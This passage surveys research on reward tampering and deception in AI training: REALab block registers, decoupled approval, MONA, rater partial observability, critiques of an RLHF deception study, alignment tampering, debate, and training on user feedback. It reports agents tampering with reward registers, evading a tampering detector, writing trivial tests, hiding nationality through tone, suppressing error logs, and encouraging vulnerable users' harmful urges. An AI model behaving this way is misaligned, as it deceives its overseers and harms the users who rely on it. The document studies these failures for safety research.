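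In ordinary learning, the agent always receives feedback on the action it took, which is 1 for the fix and 10 for the edit, so it learns to edit the form. In decoupled learning, all four feedback values can occur. If the agent edits the form with probability p, the fix receives 1 + 10p on average and the edit receives 10p. At p = 50%, the averages are 6 and 5. The fix's average is higher by 1 whatever p is, so training makes editing rarer.

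The result changes if the bonus applies only to queries about editing the form. For example, the edit might add a note that persuades the owner that such edits are useful but doesn't change her opinion of anything else. The bottom row of the table is then 1 and 10. The fix now receives 1 on average and the edit still receives 10p, so the edit scores higher on average once p exceeds 10%. Training makes editing rarer below that threshold, but above it training makes editing more common, which raises its average rating further. A bonus of 100 would lower the threshold to 1%.

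Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing". They suggest that the guarantee might still hold with high probability if the policy rarely chooses these actions, but they do not prove it. In the example, the method would protect a policy that starts out honest but not one that already tampers in a fifth of its episodes.

Drawing the action and the query independently at each step may not be enough either. A Q-learning version of the method keeps a running estimate of each action's rating. When the estimate is higher for editing the form, the agent both edits and queries about editing more often. Queries about editing therefore tend to occur when ratings are inflated, which makes editing look better than it is over the whole of training. Making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely selects corrects this. The researchers prove that, with this correction, the learned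 ranking of actions converges to the overseer's ranking. They ran each version 100 times on the two-action example. The corrected version preferred the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs for the uncorrected version and none for approval learning without decoupling.

They also generated 1,000 small random problems with ten states and four actions each, and scaled the corruption to be larger than the rewards. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval earned at least 80% of the overseer's own score in every problem. The same algorithm without decoupling did so in 35%.

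### Ratings stored in movable blocks

The designers of these small problems specify the corruption by hand, whereas in REALab, a simulator described by Kumar and colleagues, it arises from simulated physics. The agent controls an avatar that collects apples in three-dimensional rooms. The rooms also contain registers, which are pairs of blocks that store the agent's feedback as the distance between them along one axis. The agent can push, carry or throw these blocks like any other object.

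Each pair of blocks has a base and an offset block. To record a rating, the feedback program places the offset block at the right distance from the base's original position. The agent then reads the actual gap between the two blocks. If the agent has moved the offset block, only the current reading is wrong, because the next rating puts the block back in place. If it has moved the base, every later reading is wrong too.

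Uesato and colleagues trained agents on the Unlock Door task. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first. The researchers compared the number the feedback program wrote with the number the agent read, and counted an episode as tampered with if the two ever differed by more than 10.

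This measure also counts accidents. Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks undisturbed. Other agents therefore need to be compared with one that has a secure reward channel and gains nothing by moving the blocks. That agent still exceeded the limit in 6% of episodes.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
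|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent ignored the apples and went straight to the registers, which it carried off. Most of the improvement over this agent came from optimizing approval one step at a time. An agent trained that way, but without decoupling, gathered apples and tampered only when its route took it past a register, which it threw before going back to the apples. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering, and with policy gradients it reduced the tampering rate to that of the secure agent.

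In Unlock Door, the simulated overseer did not try to mark tampering down. On a second task, the researchers trained the overseer to mark it down. Every approval-based agent then tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for the standard agent. Decoupling helps most when the overseer cannot recognize tampering, which is also when a designer would most want help.

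The detector was a neural network trained on labelled episodes from agents with and without secure rewards. On a standard agent it had not seen before, it missed none of the episodes with tampering. The researchers then trained a new agent against the detector, subtracting its estimated probability of tampering from the reward and ending any episode in which that estimate passed 50%. The new agent eventually learned to evade the detector, and tampered without triggering it in 46% of episodes. Standard agents moved one block into position, but this agent spun between the two blocks and nudged each a little at a time.

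Tampering gave a standard agent observed returns roughly 300 times those of the secure agent, so training strongly rewarded exploiting any gap in the detector. The rise from 78% to 84% means little, because standard agents' tampering rates varied by 20% across runs. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining a detector with a method that doesn't reward undetected tampering. A developer could also keep the detector out of training and use it to decide whether to deploy the agent. If an agent is trained against the detector and learns to evade it late in training, the developer may mistakenly think the penalty has stopped the tampering.

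Results with imitation learners show that the harm depends heavily on the kind of corruption. Their registers stored the number of the action a demonstrator would take, so a block in the wrong place led them to copy a different action. Compared with training through a secure channel, one imitation method lost about half its return and another about three quarters. The same constant shift in the stored number does little harm to decoupled approval, which depends only on differences between ratings.

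The corruption in REALab is mostly of this convenient kind. Its blocks can shift all later feedback by a constant or change the current reading, but they cannot permanently raise the feedback for particular actions. Uesato and colleagues note that the assumption in their proofs does not strictly hold in REALab, so the results go somewhat beyond the theory. However, the experiments do not test a lasting bonus for tampering alone, which is the case in which the two-action example breaks down.

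The registers also had nothing to do with collecting apples. Kumar and colleagues sometimes had to place them near the apples, because otherwise the agents never discovered that they could tamper. An assistant that talks to its user doesn't have this separation between its task and its source of feedback, since its job includes influencing what the user thinks. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test", meaning that a method's failure there is a strong reason not to use it elsewhere, while success is weaker evidence in its favor.

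### Optimizing one step for its expected usefulness

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, keeps the step-by-step approval, but the overseer rates the action the agent actually takes. At each step the agent maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The forecast can look as far ahead as the overseer likes, but it must not use what happens after the agent acts. In practice, the developers cut each recorded episode into one-step episodes and run an ordinary training algorithm on them.

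The method targets multi-step reward hacking, which requires at least two steps, such as writing a weak test and then writing code that passes it. *MONA* compares the method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both use the same step-by-step rewards, but only ordinary reinforcement learning also uses a later reward to reinforce the earlier steps that led to it.

In the first environment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote the program. Another copy of the model graded the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended on the share of those tests it passed, with a small penalty for length. The researchers told the model to behave like a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

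After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had found the weakness. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each on an already sorted list, and then wrote a function that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It earned less reward in training than the ordinary agent but did better on hidden tests.

The second environment used made-up loan applications. The model first summarized an application for a decision-maker who should not know the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan based on its own summary. The researchers made the correct answer depend entirely on nationality (accept the Welsh, reject the English), and it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. The model earned 1 for a correct decision and −1 for an incorrect one, so it could average at most 0.4 if it ignored nationality. A monitor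 penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher and almost never triggered the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through tone. Given two otherwise identical applications, it described the English woman's finances more doubtfully than the Welsh woman's. When the researchers swapped only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

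The penalty does not seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, but it still relied on tone. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training.

The researchers also tested whether the trick took two steps by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the copy's decisions received nearly as much reward as the agent's own, so the tone of the summaries was influencing a reader that had not learned any special signal. Later, the agent's decisions received more reward than the copy's, which suggests that the agent had learned both to write a signal and to read it.

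The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a gridworld in which an agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, so the agent is meant to earn this reward only once. The agent can get both boxes into the hole if it first blocks the camera's view with one of them. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports how often this happened in the original experiment's released data. Ordinary training produced this hack in 91.5% of episodes and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%.

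MONA could have succeeded because its agents never tried the hack. To rule this out, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA stopped the blocking and taught the intended behaviour in about as many steps as training from scratch. Agents trained to look further ahead hacked more often, but they could safely look further when blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one. But a developer will seldom know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

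### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting a frozen model decide each loan from the agent's summary and used the reward for that decision as the approval. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen model through tone, and nationality again determined the decisions. The frozen model was a separate evaluator, but its verdict rested on a summary the agent had written. (Training on feedback that users give after seeing an outcome raises related problems.)

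Better forecasters can also bring the problem back. *MONA* describes an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a loan summary will do. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high reward and bid the price up without mentioning that anything is wrong. The overseer would then approve the hack without understanding it. In the safest but most restrictive design, the overseer approves an action only if it fits a plan that the overseer could carry out. The paper usually has the overseer judge how useful an action looks, without seeing what the agent does next.

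This lowers performance because an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to learn a strategy whose value the overseer cannot foresee, whether the strategy is a hack or a brilliant idea. The paper's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol and which top players at first took for a blunder. An agent trained with MONA can still improve on its teacher. If the approval equals the future reward that an expert would go on to earn, the agent provably does at least as well as the expert. The researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 because developers could still find and patch those systems' hacks.

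MONA would not have stopped the agent in the programming task from copying the expected outputs of its tests into the program, because that takes only one step. The method also does not rule out a longer hack whose early steps happen to earn approval for other reasons. Another experiment, which used a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude, but the bidders never did so consistently, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

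Heath tested what happens when the approval comes from a learned model. In the original Camera Dropbox experiment, the approval came from a policy that already solved the task perfectly. Heath instead trained one simple classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their outputs as the approval. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did the task properly only 11.9% of the time.

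That result is weak evidence about safety, since an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might produce a competent agent, or it might bring the hack back.

### Human overseers and larger actions

None of these experiments used a human overseer during training. In REALab, the ratings came from a network that had already learned the task from secure rewards. A designer who had such a network for a real task would hardly need the method. The loan and programming tasks are more encouraging, because their approval signals checked only one or two narrow things and MONA still prevented the hacks. In Camera Dropbox, though, when noise was added to the approval, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well, which increases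 the risk of hacking.

Decoupling is particularly awkward for human raters. The owner of the invoicing program would have to rate a change the agent may never make, and imagine its effects on her invoices. The REALab agents also trained for about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. Uesato and colleagues point to earlier approval-based systems that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, but those systems did not decouple the ratings from the actions.

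How well optimizing one step at a time prevents tampering also depends on how much an agent can do in a single step. The avatar in REALab needs many small movements to reach a register and carry it away, so an agent optimizing each step separately has little reason to start. But a coding agent can rewrite the program and its tests with a single command, and the method gives no protection against a hack that fits within one step. *MONA* advises designers to keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, but acknowledges that this may be a severe constraint for very capable systems.

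People's feedback is also likely to break the assumption that corruption affects all queries equally. If the owner comes to like confident reports after reading them for a week, she will rate those reports higher, but not reports that list doubts. Her new preference may also last, whereas the bonus in the two-action example ended with the step. The 10% threshold would then apply to the share of ratings she gives while she has that preference, and an agent that had persuaded her once could cross it without persuading her again.

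## Studies of human raters who see only what the model shows

Like the owner of the invoicing program, paid raters often see only part of an episode, because reading everything a model did takes a long time. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what RLHF teaches a policy under these conditions.

### Looking better, and paying to look good

In the standard theory of RLHF, a rater compares two episodes and tends to prefer the one with the higher return, which is the total reward over the episode. Enough comparisons reveal the return of every episode up to an added constant, and the constant makes no difference to which policy is best. Lang and colleagues keep this rater but restrict her view. An episode s produces observations O(s), such as a log, and she forms beliefs B about which episodes could have produced them. She then compares the returns she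 expects on average. A learning algorithm that assumes she saw everything will credit the episode with

G_obs(s) = Σ_s′ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where G is the true return and s′ runs over the episodes she considers possible. RLHF therefore trains the policy to produce episodes that look good to her.

If G_obs is higher than G, the rater overestimates the episode, and if it is lower she underestimates it. Two kinds of failure follow, both defined by comparison with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best:

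- Deceptive inflation: the rater overestimates the policy by more, on average, than she overestimates the reference policy, and it looks better to her than the reference does.
- Overjustification: the rater underestimates the policy by less than she underestimates the reference policy, but its true return is lower. The policy has paid a real cost to make a good impression.

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting on last week's work. The supervisor ends up better informed, but they have no time left to plan. Their main theorem assumes that the state of the world fully determines what the rater sees. Under that assumption, if RLHF settles on a policy that is not truly best, and would not have chosen the best one, the chosen policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

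In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and can then choose to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on graphics cards. Installing the driver is worth 1 point, and installing CUDA adds 10. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5. The agent can also add a few characters to the command to suppress error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. Suppose a hidden failure subtracts 10, because the user would want to know about it.

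If a log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or hidden a failure. The table gives the average value of each policy to a trusting rater, who puts the chance of a hidden failure at 20%, and to a suspicious rater, who puts it at 80%.

| Chance that CUDA installs | What the agent does | True value | Value to the trusting rater | Value to the suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
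| 50% | Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 50% | Tries CUDA, errors hidden | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 20% | Stops after the driver | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| 20% | Tries CUDA, errors visible | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 20% | Tries CUDA, errors hidden | −5 | 1.4 | −3.4 |

When CUDA installs successfully half the time, the trusting rater teaches the agent to hide its errors (deceptive inflation), while the suspicious rater teaches it the right policy. When CUDA installs only 20% of the time, the agent should stop after the driver, but neither rater teaches it to. The trusting rater again rewards hiding errors. The suspicious rater mistakes an honest short log for a concealed failure, so the agent gets better ratings by attempting an installation it should have skipped, in full view of the rater (overjustification). Lang and colleagues show that in this example,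 no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy if CUDA's chance of installing is above zero but below one third.

The rater in this theory is better than most real ones because she has coherent beliefs and averages over them correctly. The theory also leaves out what the agent tells her, since her observations depend only on the state of the world. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that lies in its report.

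### Correcting for what the rater saw

A developer who knew what the rater believed on seeing each log could account for those beliefs by looking for a return function that explains her choices given them. Lang and colleagues prove exactly how much such feedback can reveal. Two return functions produce identical choices if they differ only by a constant and by a change that averages to zero under the rater's beliefs, whatever she observes. The ambiguity is the set of such zero-average changes that some reward function could produce, written ker B ∩ im Γ, where B is the matrix of the rater's beliefs and Γ turns rewards into returns. If this set contains only zero, the feedback determines which policy is best.

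Some ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two cases. If she thinks them equally likely, adding 100 to the value of one and subtracting 100 from the other changes none of her comparisons, so more ratings of the same kind would not help. A learning algorithm could settle on a reward function that gives 100 extra for success with errors suppressed, and the agent would then learn to suppress them.

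In a second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. A successful NumPy installation is silent unless the agent asks for a long log, which the user would rather not read. Under ordinary RLHF, the agent again learns the wrong behavior: it produces the long log if the rater doubts silent ones, and skips NumPy if the rater trusts them too much. But in this case, knowing the rater's beliefs fully solves the problem. Other logs leave no doubt about what happened, so they determine the value of stopping after Python. The value of a silent success can then be inferred from the rater's evaluation of the ambiguous silent log.

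Lang and colleagues tested the correction with a simulated rater in four versions of these examples. Ordinary RLHF missed the best policy in all four, while the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck because, according to the theory, the feedback in that case did not determine which policy was best.

The practical obstacle is finding out what raters believe. Small mistakes about this do limited damage when no ambiguity remains, but beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody holds beliefs about every detail of a computer's state. The developer would probably have to model raters' beliefs about the few features that matter to the raters. Lang and colleagues also mention mixing a few expensive ratings based on a full view with many cheap ones based on a partial view, and urge developers to let evaluators see everything where possible.

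### A disputed experiment with time-limited raters

The best-known attempt to observe such effects in people is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which tested small models on two tasks before and after RLHF. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

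Two groups of raters took part. One was 35 experienced readers hired through a freelancing site, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The other was ten engineering and computer science students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. The programmers had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which model had produced an output. Each version of the model answered 250 questions per task. The researchers compared the verdicts with reliable answers, which came from people who had worked without a time limit for the story questions and from the benchmark's own tests, about 34 per program, for the code.

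Training used automatic stand-ins for the raters. For the questions, one reward model was trained to reproduce earlier human verdicts on similar arguments, and another to reproduce users' general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
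|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. With the first reward model, raters ended up doing worse than chance. They don't seem to have put in less effort. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's output (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. After training, the model's false arguments contradicted themselves less often and sometimes included invented statistics. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which the programs tended to pass.

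In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether this experiment is clear evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, as it first appeared to be. They had set out to build on the experiment, and they examined its code. The question-answering models they trained each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

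Chandna and colleagues suspected that missing information was the cause. The training program cut each story off after about 480 tokens. They had another language model, GPT-4o, compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, with none of the story. The policy usually could not find out which answer was right, and the reward model could not have recognized it, so training could improve only how convincing the argument sounded.

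They then reran the version with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the story. Accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose.

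The programming task had a milder version of the problem. Roughly a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and the model could write at most 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that people find hard to check. Chandna and colleagues doubted that truncation accounted for most of the effect in this task, but they did not rerun it. They also did not rerun the questions with the other reward model or repeat any of the tests with human raters. They object to treating this experiment as a measure of how much standard training leads models to mislead people, but they do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to do so.

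The original researchers replied that the reward model's limits were part of the design. They argued that real raters in a hurry cannot check a long article either, and that truncation is common in popular training software, particularly among developers without the computing power of the largest companies. Because they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception, they still considered the result unintended, though they granted that people could disagree about what counts as unintended. Chandna and colleagues point out that the published paper mentions none of these design choices. A developer who wanted a model to answer questions about stories would consider them serious bugs.

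The critique is more convincing about standard RLHF. Even so, raters did approve more wrong outputs from these particular models after training, and the question-answering results show what happened when a reward model had only the policy's own argument to judge from. In the rerun, supplying the story raised accuracy from near chance to 72% with the same model and prompts, which suggests that outside information can matter a lot. But the gain can't all be credited to better evaluation, because the policy received the story too.

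### When the raters are right and training still goes wrong

Raters can judge every pair of answers correctly and still train a reward model to favor something they never wanted. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, start from two facts about RLHF. The policy writes the answers that raters compare, and a comparison records which answer was better but not why. Suppose the coding agent's good reports all happen to recommend a particular accounting package, and its poor ones don't. The owner chooses the good reports, but her choices don't show that she was indifferent to the recommendation, so a reward model trained on them may learn to reward it.

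(Their term is wider than "tampering" as defined earlier. The policy need not gain any reward by influencing the data, and the influence may simply entrench a behaviour it already has.)

To test this, Hahm and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to respond to prompts containing "can you" with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not, about equally often. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt were paired. In 41.2% of pairs only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human raters following the same procedure produced a similar imbalance, 36.1% against 1.3%.

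Given pairs of answers that were alike except for the word "AI", GPT-4.1 chose the answer without it 79.4% of the time. But the reward model fitted to GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with "AI" higher in 76.9% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning against that reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%, as did direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Sampling sixteen answers and keeping the highest-scoring one raised the share from 20% to 60%.

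The same sampling method amplified all nine of the other biases tested, including sexism, praise for Coca-Cola and talk of self-preservation. The amplification did not require the special trigger phrase. With a policy that linked quality and keyword on every prompt, the rate of biased answers rose from 45.4% with one sample to 97.2% with sixteen. The increase was smaller when the biased answers were only slightly better, from 11.0% to 33.2%, and there was no increase when they were no better.

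Hahm and colleagues tested four independent reward models that had never seen the policy's data and that preferred answers without the keyword when all else was equal, but picking the highest-scoring answer still spread the bias. This happens because the answers with the keyword can also be the better ones. If half the answers carry the keyword and each of them is better than every answer without it, even a perfect judge of quality picking the best of four answers would choose one with the keyword unless all four lacked it, which means 94% of the time (1 − 0.5⁴). Decoupled approval doesn't prevent this either, because the policy also generates the answers that the overseer rates.

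The contaminated data can affect other models too. When two ordinary small models were trained with reward models fitted to the contaminated comparisons, the keyword rate rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These effects were much smaller than in the doctored policy. But mixing the contaminated pairs into ordinary data at a rate of only 5% made sampling amplify the bias about as much as the fully contaminated set did.

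Standard defences against reward hacking either failed to limit the bias or limited it with less improvement in answer quality. With one of three specialized reward models, the bias reached 100%, though the answers beat the original policy's more than 90% of the time. With the other two, the bias was 59% and 67%, but the answers won only 64% and 70% of comparisons. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model suppressed the bias by the fifth round, again with less improvement in quality. A detector that looked for two distinct clusters of answers, one scoring higher than the other, had a false positive rate of 56%.

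Hahm and colleagues trained the original fault into the model, and they say it is an open question whether ordinary training produces such links between quality and unwanted behaviour by itself. The experiment shows that RLHF will amplify such a link once it exists. They conclude that developers need to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour when they generate answers, label them or optimize the policy. For example, developers could get some of the answers from a source other than the policy. They could also collect ratings on pairs of answers that differ in little but the keyword, as the researchers did to test the reward models, and train on them. However, they would first have to suspect the keyword.

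### Giving raters something else to go on

Reference answers are the most direct remedy for raters' mistakes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness instead of the imitation raters' judgments. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This works only for tasks whose answers someone already knows, which excludes most of the work people want from an agent. A developer can still mix in some tasks with known answers to measure how often raters are fooled.

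Judges can have some facts checked without reading the source themselves. In some earlier debate experiments, a program marked whether each quotation matched the source text word for word, so a judge who had not read the story could dismiss invented quotations. A check like that would have caught some of the fabricated evidence in the question-answering study, but not the genuine passages that models quoted out of context to support wrong answers. To catch those, the checker has to choose what to look up in the source.

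Three minutes is very little time to judge a 5,000-token story, but the experiment did not vary the time limit, so it does not show how much more time would help. One result suggests that more time is not enough if raters cannot see what they need to check. The first reward model was based on verdicts from people who had no time limit but had not seen the whole story, and training on that reward model produced the largest rise in raters' errors.

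In debate, the rater's evidence still comes from models, but two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them. Each model has a reason to expose the other's errors. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and the rater can ask it questions. As in ordinary RLHF, the rater in consultancy hears only one side.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both with 507 members of the public across five experiments. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft, and each offered one true and one false statement. Participants chose a statement, read an exchange between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 (three turns of up to 100 words each), and chose again. Each person judged only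 one debate. The researchers designed the questions so that about half the participants would start with a mistaken view of the subject.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). Because the two groups started at different levels, the gain from debate may be smaller than it looks, and the gap of about nine points between the final figures is a more cautious estimate. More than two in five judges still chose the false statement after the debate. A weighted vote among several judges did better, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. On a related point that was not the one debated, accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Weaker AI models acting as judges mostly did not improve by a comparable amount.

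An earlier study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), shows more clearly how hearing only one side affects a rater. In it, 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 consultancies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as debater or consultant. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. The consultancy average changed little because large shifts in both directions nearly cancelled out. When the consultant argued for the truth and the rater had started out wrong, the rater switched to the right answer 74.7% of the time. When it argued for a falsehood and the rater had started out right, the rater kept the right answer only 49.3% of the time. Among people whose general views matched the scientific consensus, 22.9% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong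 one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

These comparisons may overstate debate's advantage over consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) argues that assigning the consultant a position makes consultancy artificially weak, because the consultant must sometimes defend an answer it would not endorse. In the paper's own design, one model proposes an answer of its choice and a critic decides whether to agree, which is a fairer test of how well each method works on average. Assigned positions are still useful for studying oversight because they test how a rater fares when a capable model argues for something false.

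A critic could help the invoicing program's owner by giving her something to check. If the critique is "An invoice dated 29 February 2028 comes out with the wrong due date," she can create that invoice in the program and look at the due date. The result is outside information, so she doesn't have to trust either model. She would have to decide which model to believe if the critique were only "The report is overconfident."

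Debate seems to depend on the models having information that the judge lacks. In the earlier work that Carro and colleagues review, it helped most reliably when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Without such an advantage, it did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Two copies of one model may also share a blind spot, so that neither raises the point the rater needs. Both human studies used existing models without training them on these raters' verdicts. In one experiment that trained debaters against a weaker AI judge, accuracy on mathematical problems improved, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

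## Training on user feedback, given at once or after the outcome

The owner of the invoicing program depends on the work she rates. By the time she gives a report five stars, the report has already affected what she believes about her invoices, and perhaps her mood and her plans. A report can mislead a paid rater too, but the model usually has no information about who that rater will be, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. Users, however, talk about themselves, and some chatbots keep notes on past conversations, so a model can learn to treat different people differently.

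Developers want user feedback because thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free and satisfied users are good for business. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on it can lead to. They used simulated users, partly because training on real users in the situations they studied would have raised ethical problems.

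### Four ways to please a simulated user

The researchers built four settings in which pleasing the user conflicts with helping her.

| Setting | What the user does | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Describes an urge, such as to drink or gamble, and wants support for it | To encourage the urge |
| Booking | Asks for a ticket, room or table, but cannot see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, change the subject or cast doubt on the plan |
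| Advice | Wonders whether to try something risky, may then try it, and rates the later conversation too | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals a political view | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Training started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then applied Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes approved replies more probable and disapproved ones less probable. Unlike ordinary RLHF, KTO does not need two answers to the same prompt, so it suits the ratings that chatbot companies collect. The researchers then generated new conversations with the updated model and repeated the cycle until ratings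 stopped rising.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, although the original model had rarely shown it in most settings. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction was thinking of selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and advised her to keep the inventory straight so that nobody would notice. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also became more harmful under the same training.

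The rates of harm in these experiments do not predict rates among real users, because the booking tool failed every time and users who took the risky action had a good experience. At first, every simulated user also gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter even if only a few real users give such feedback, and they tested that case in the therapy setting.

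### Singling out 2% of users

In this test, most users were independent and rated sound advice highly. The rest were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and rewarded it for endorsing their urges. Notes on each user's background hinted at which group they belonged to. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving well with everyone else.

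Encouragement can raise a model's ratings even when only a minority of users are vulnerable. Suppose it raises a vulnerable user's rating from 5 to 9 but lowers anyone else's from 7 to 2. If the model treats everyone alike, it gains by encouraging only when more than about 56% of users are vulnerable. But if it can tell users apart and encourage only the vulnerable ones, it gains 4 points with each of them, however few there are.

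The cues can be arbitrary. In further tests with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the researchers replaced the character notes with hints about a favourite colour, and the model learned to encourage users who liked red. They also tried making the opening messages identical, so the model could tell users apart only by talking to them. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others, whose feedback never rewarded the behaviour.

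Average scores can hide this kind of targeting. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. Those tests did not contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. A developer could look for it in conversations like those used in training, but outside testers rarely have them. The model's reasoning was also of little help, because when the researchers had one trained model reason before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user.

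### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer relying on those tests might have concluded that the problem was under control.

Before training, they also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful. They tried a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point harm scale, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every setting.

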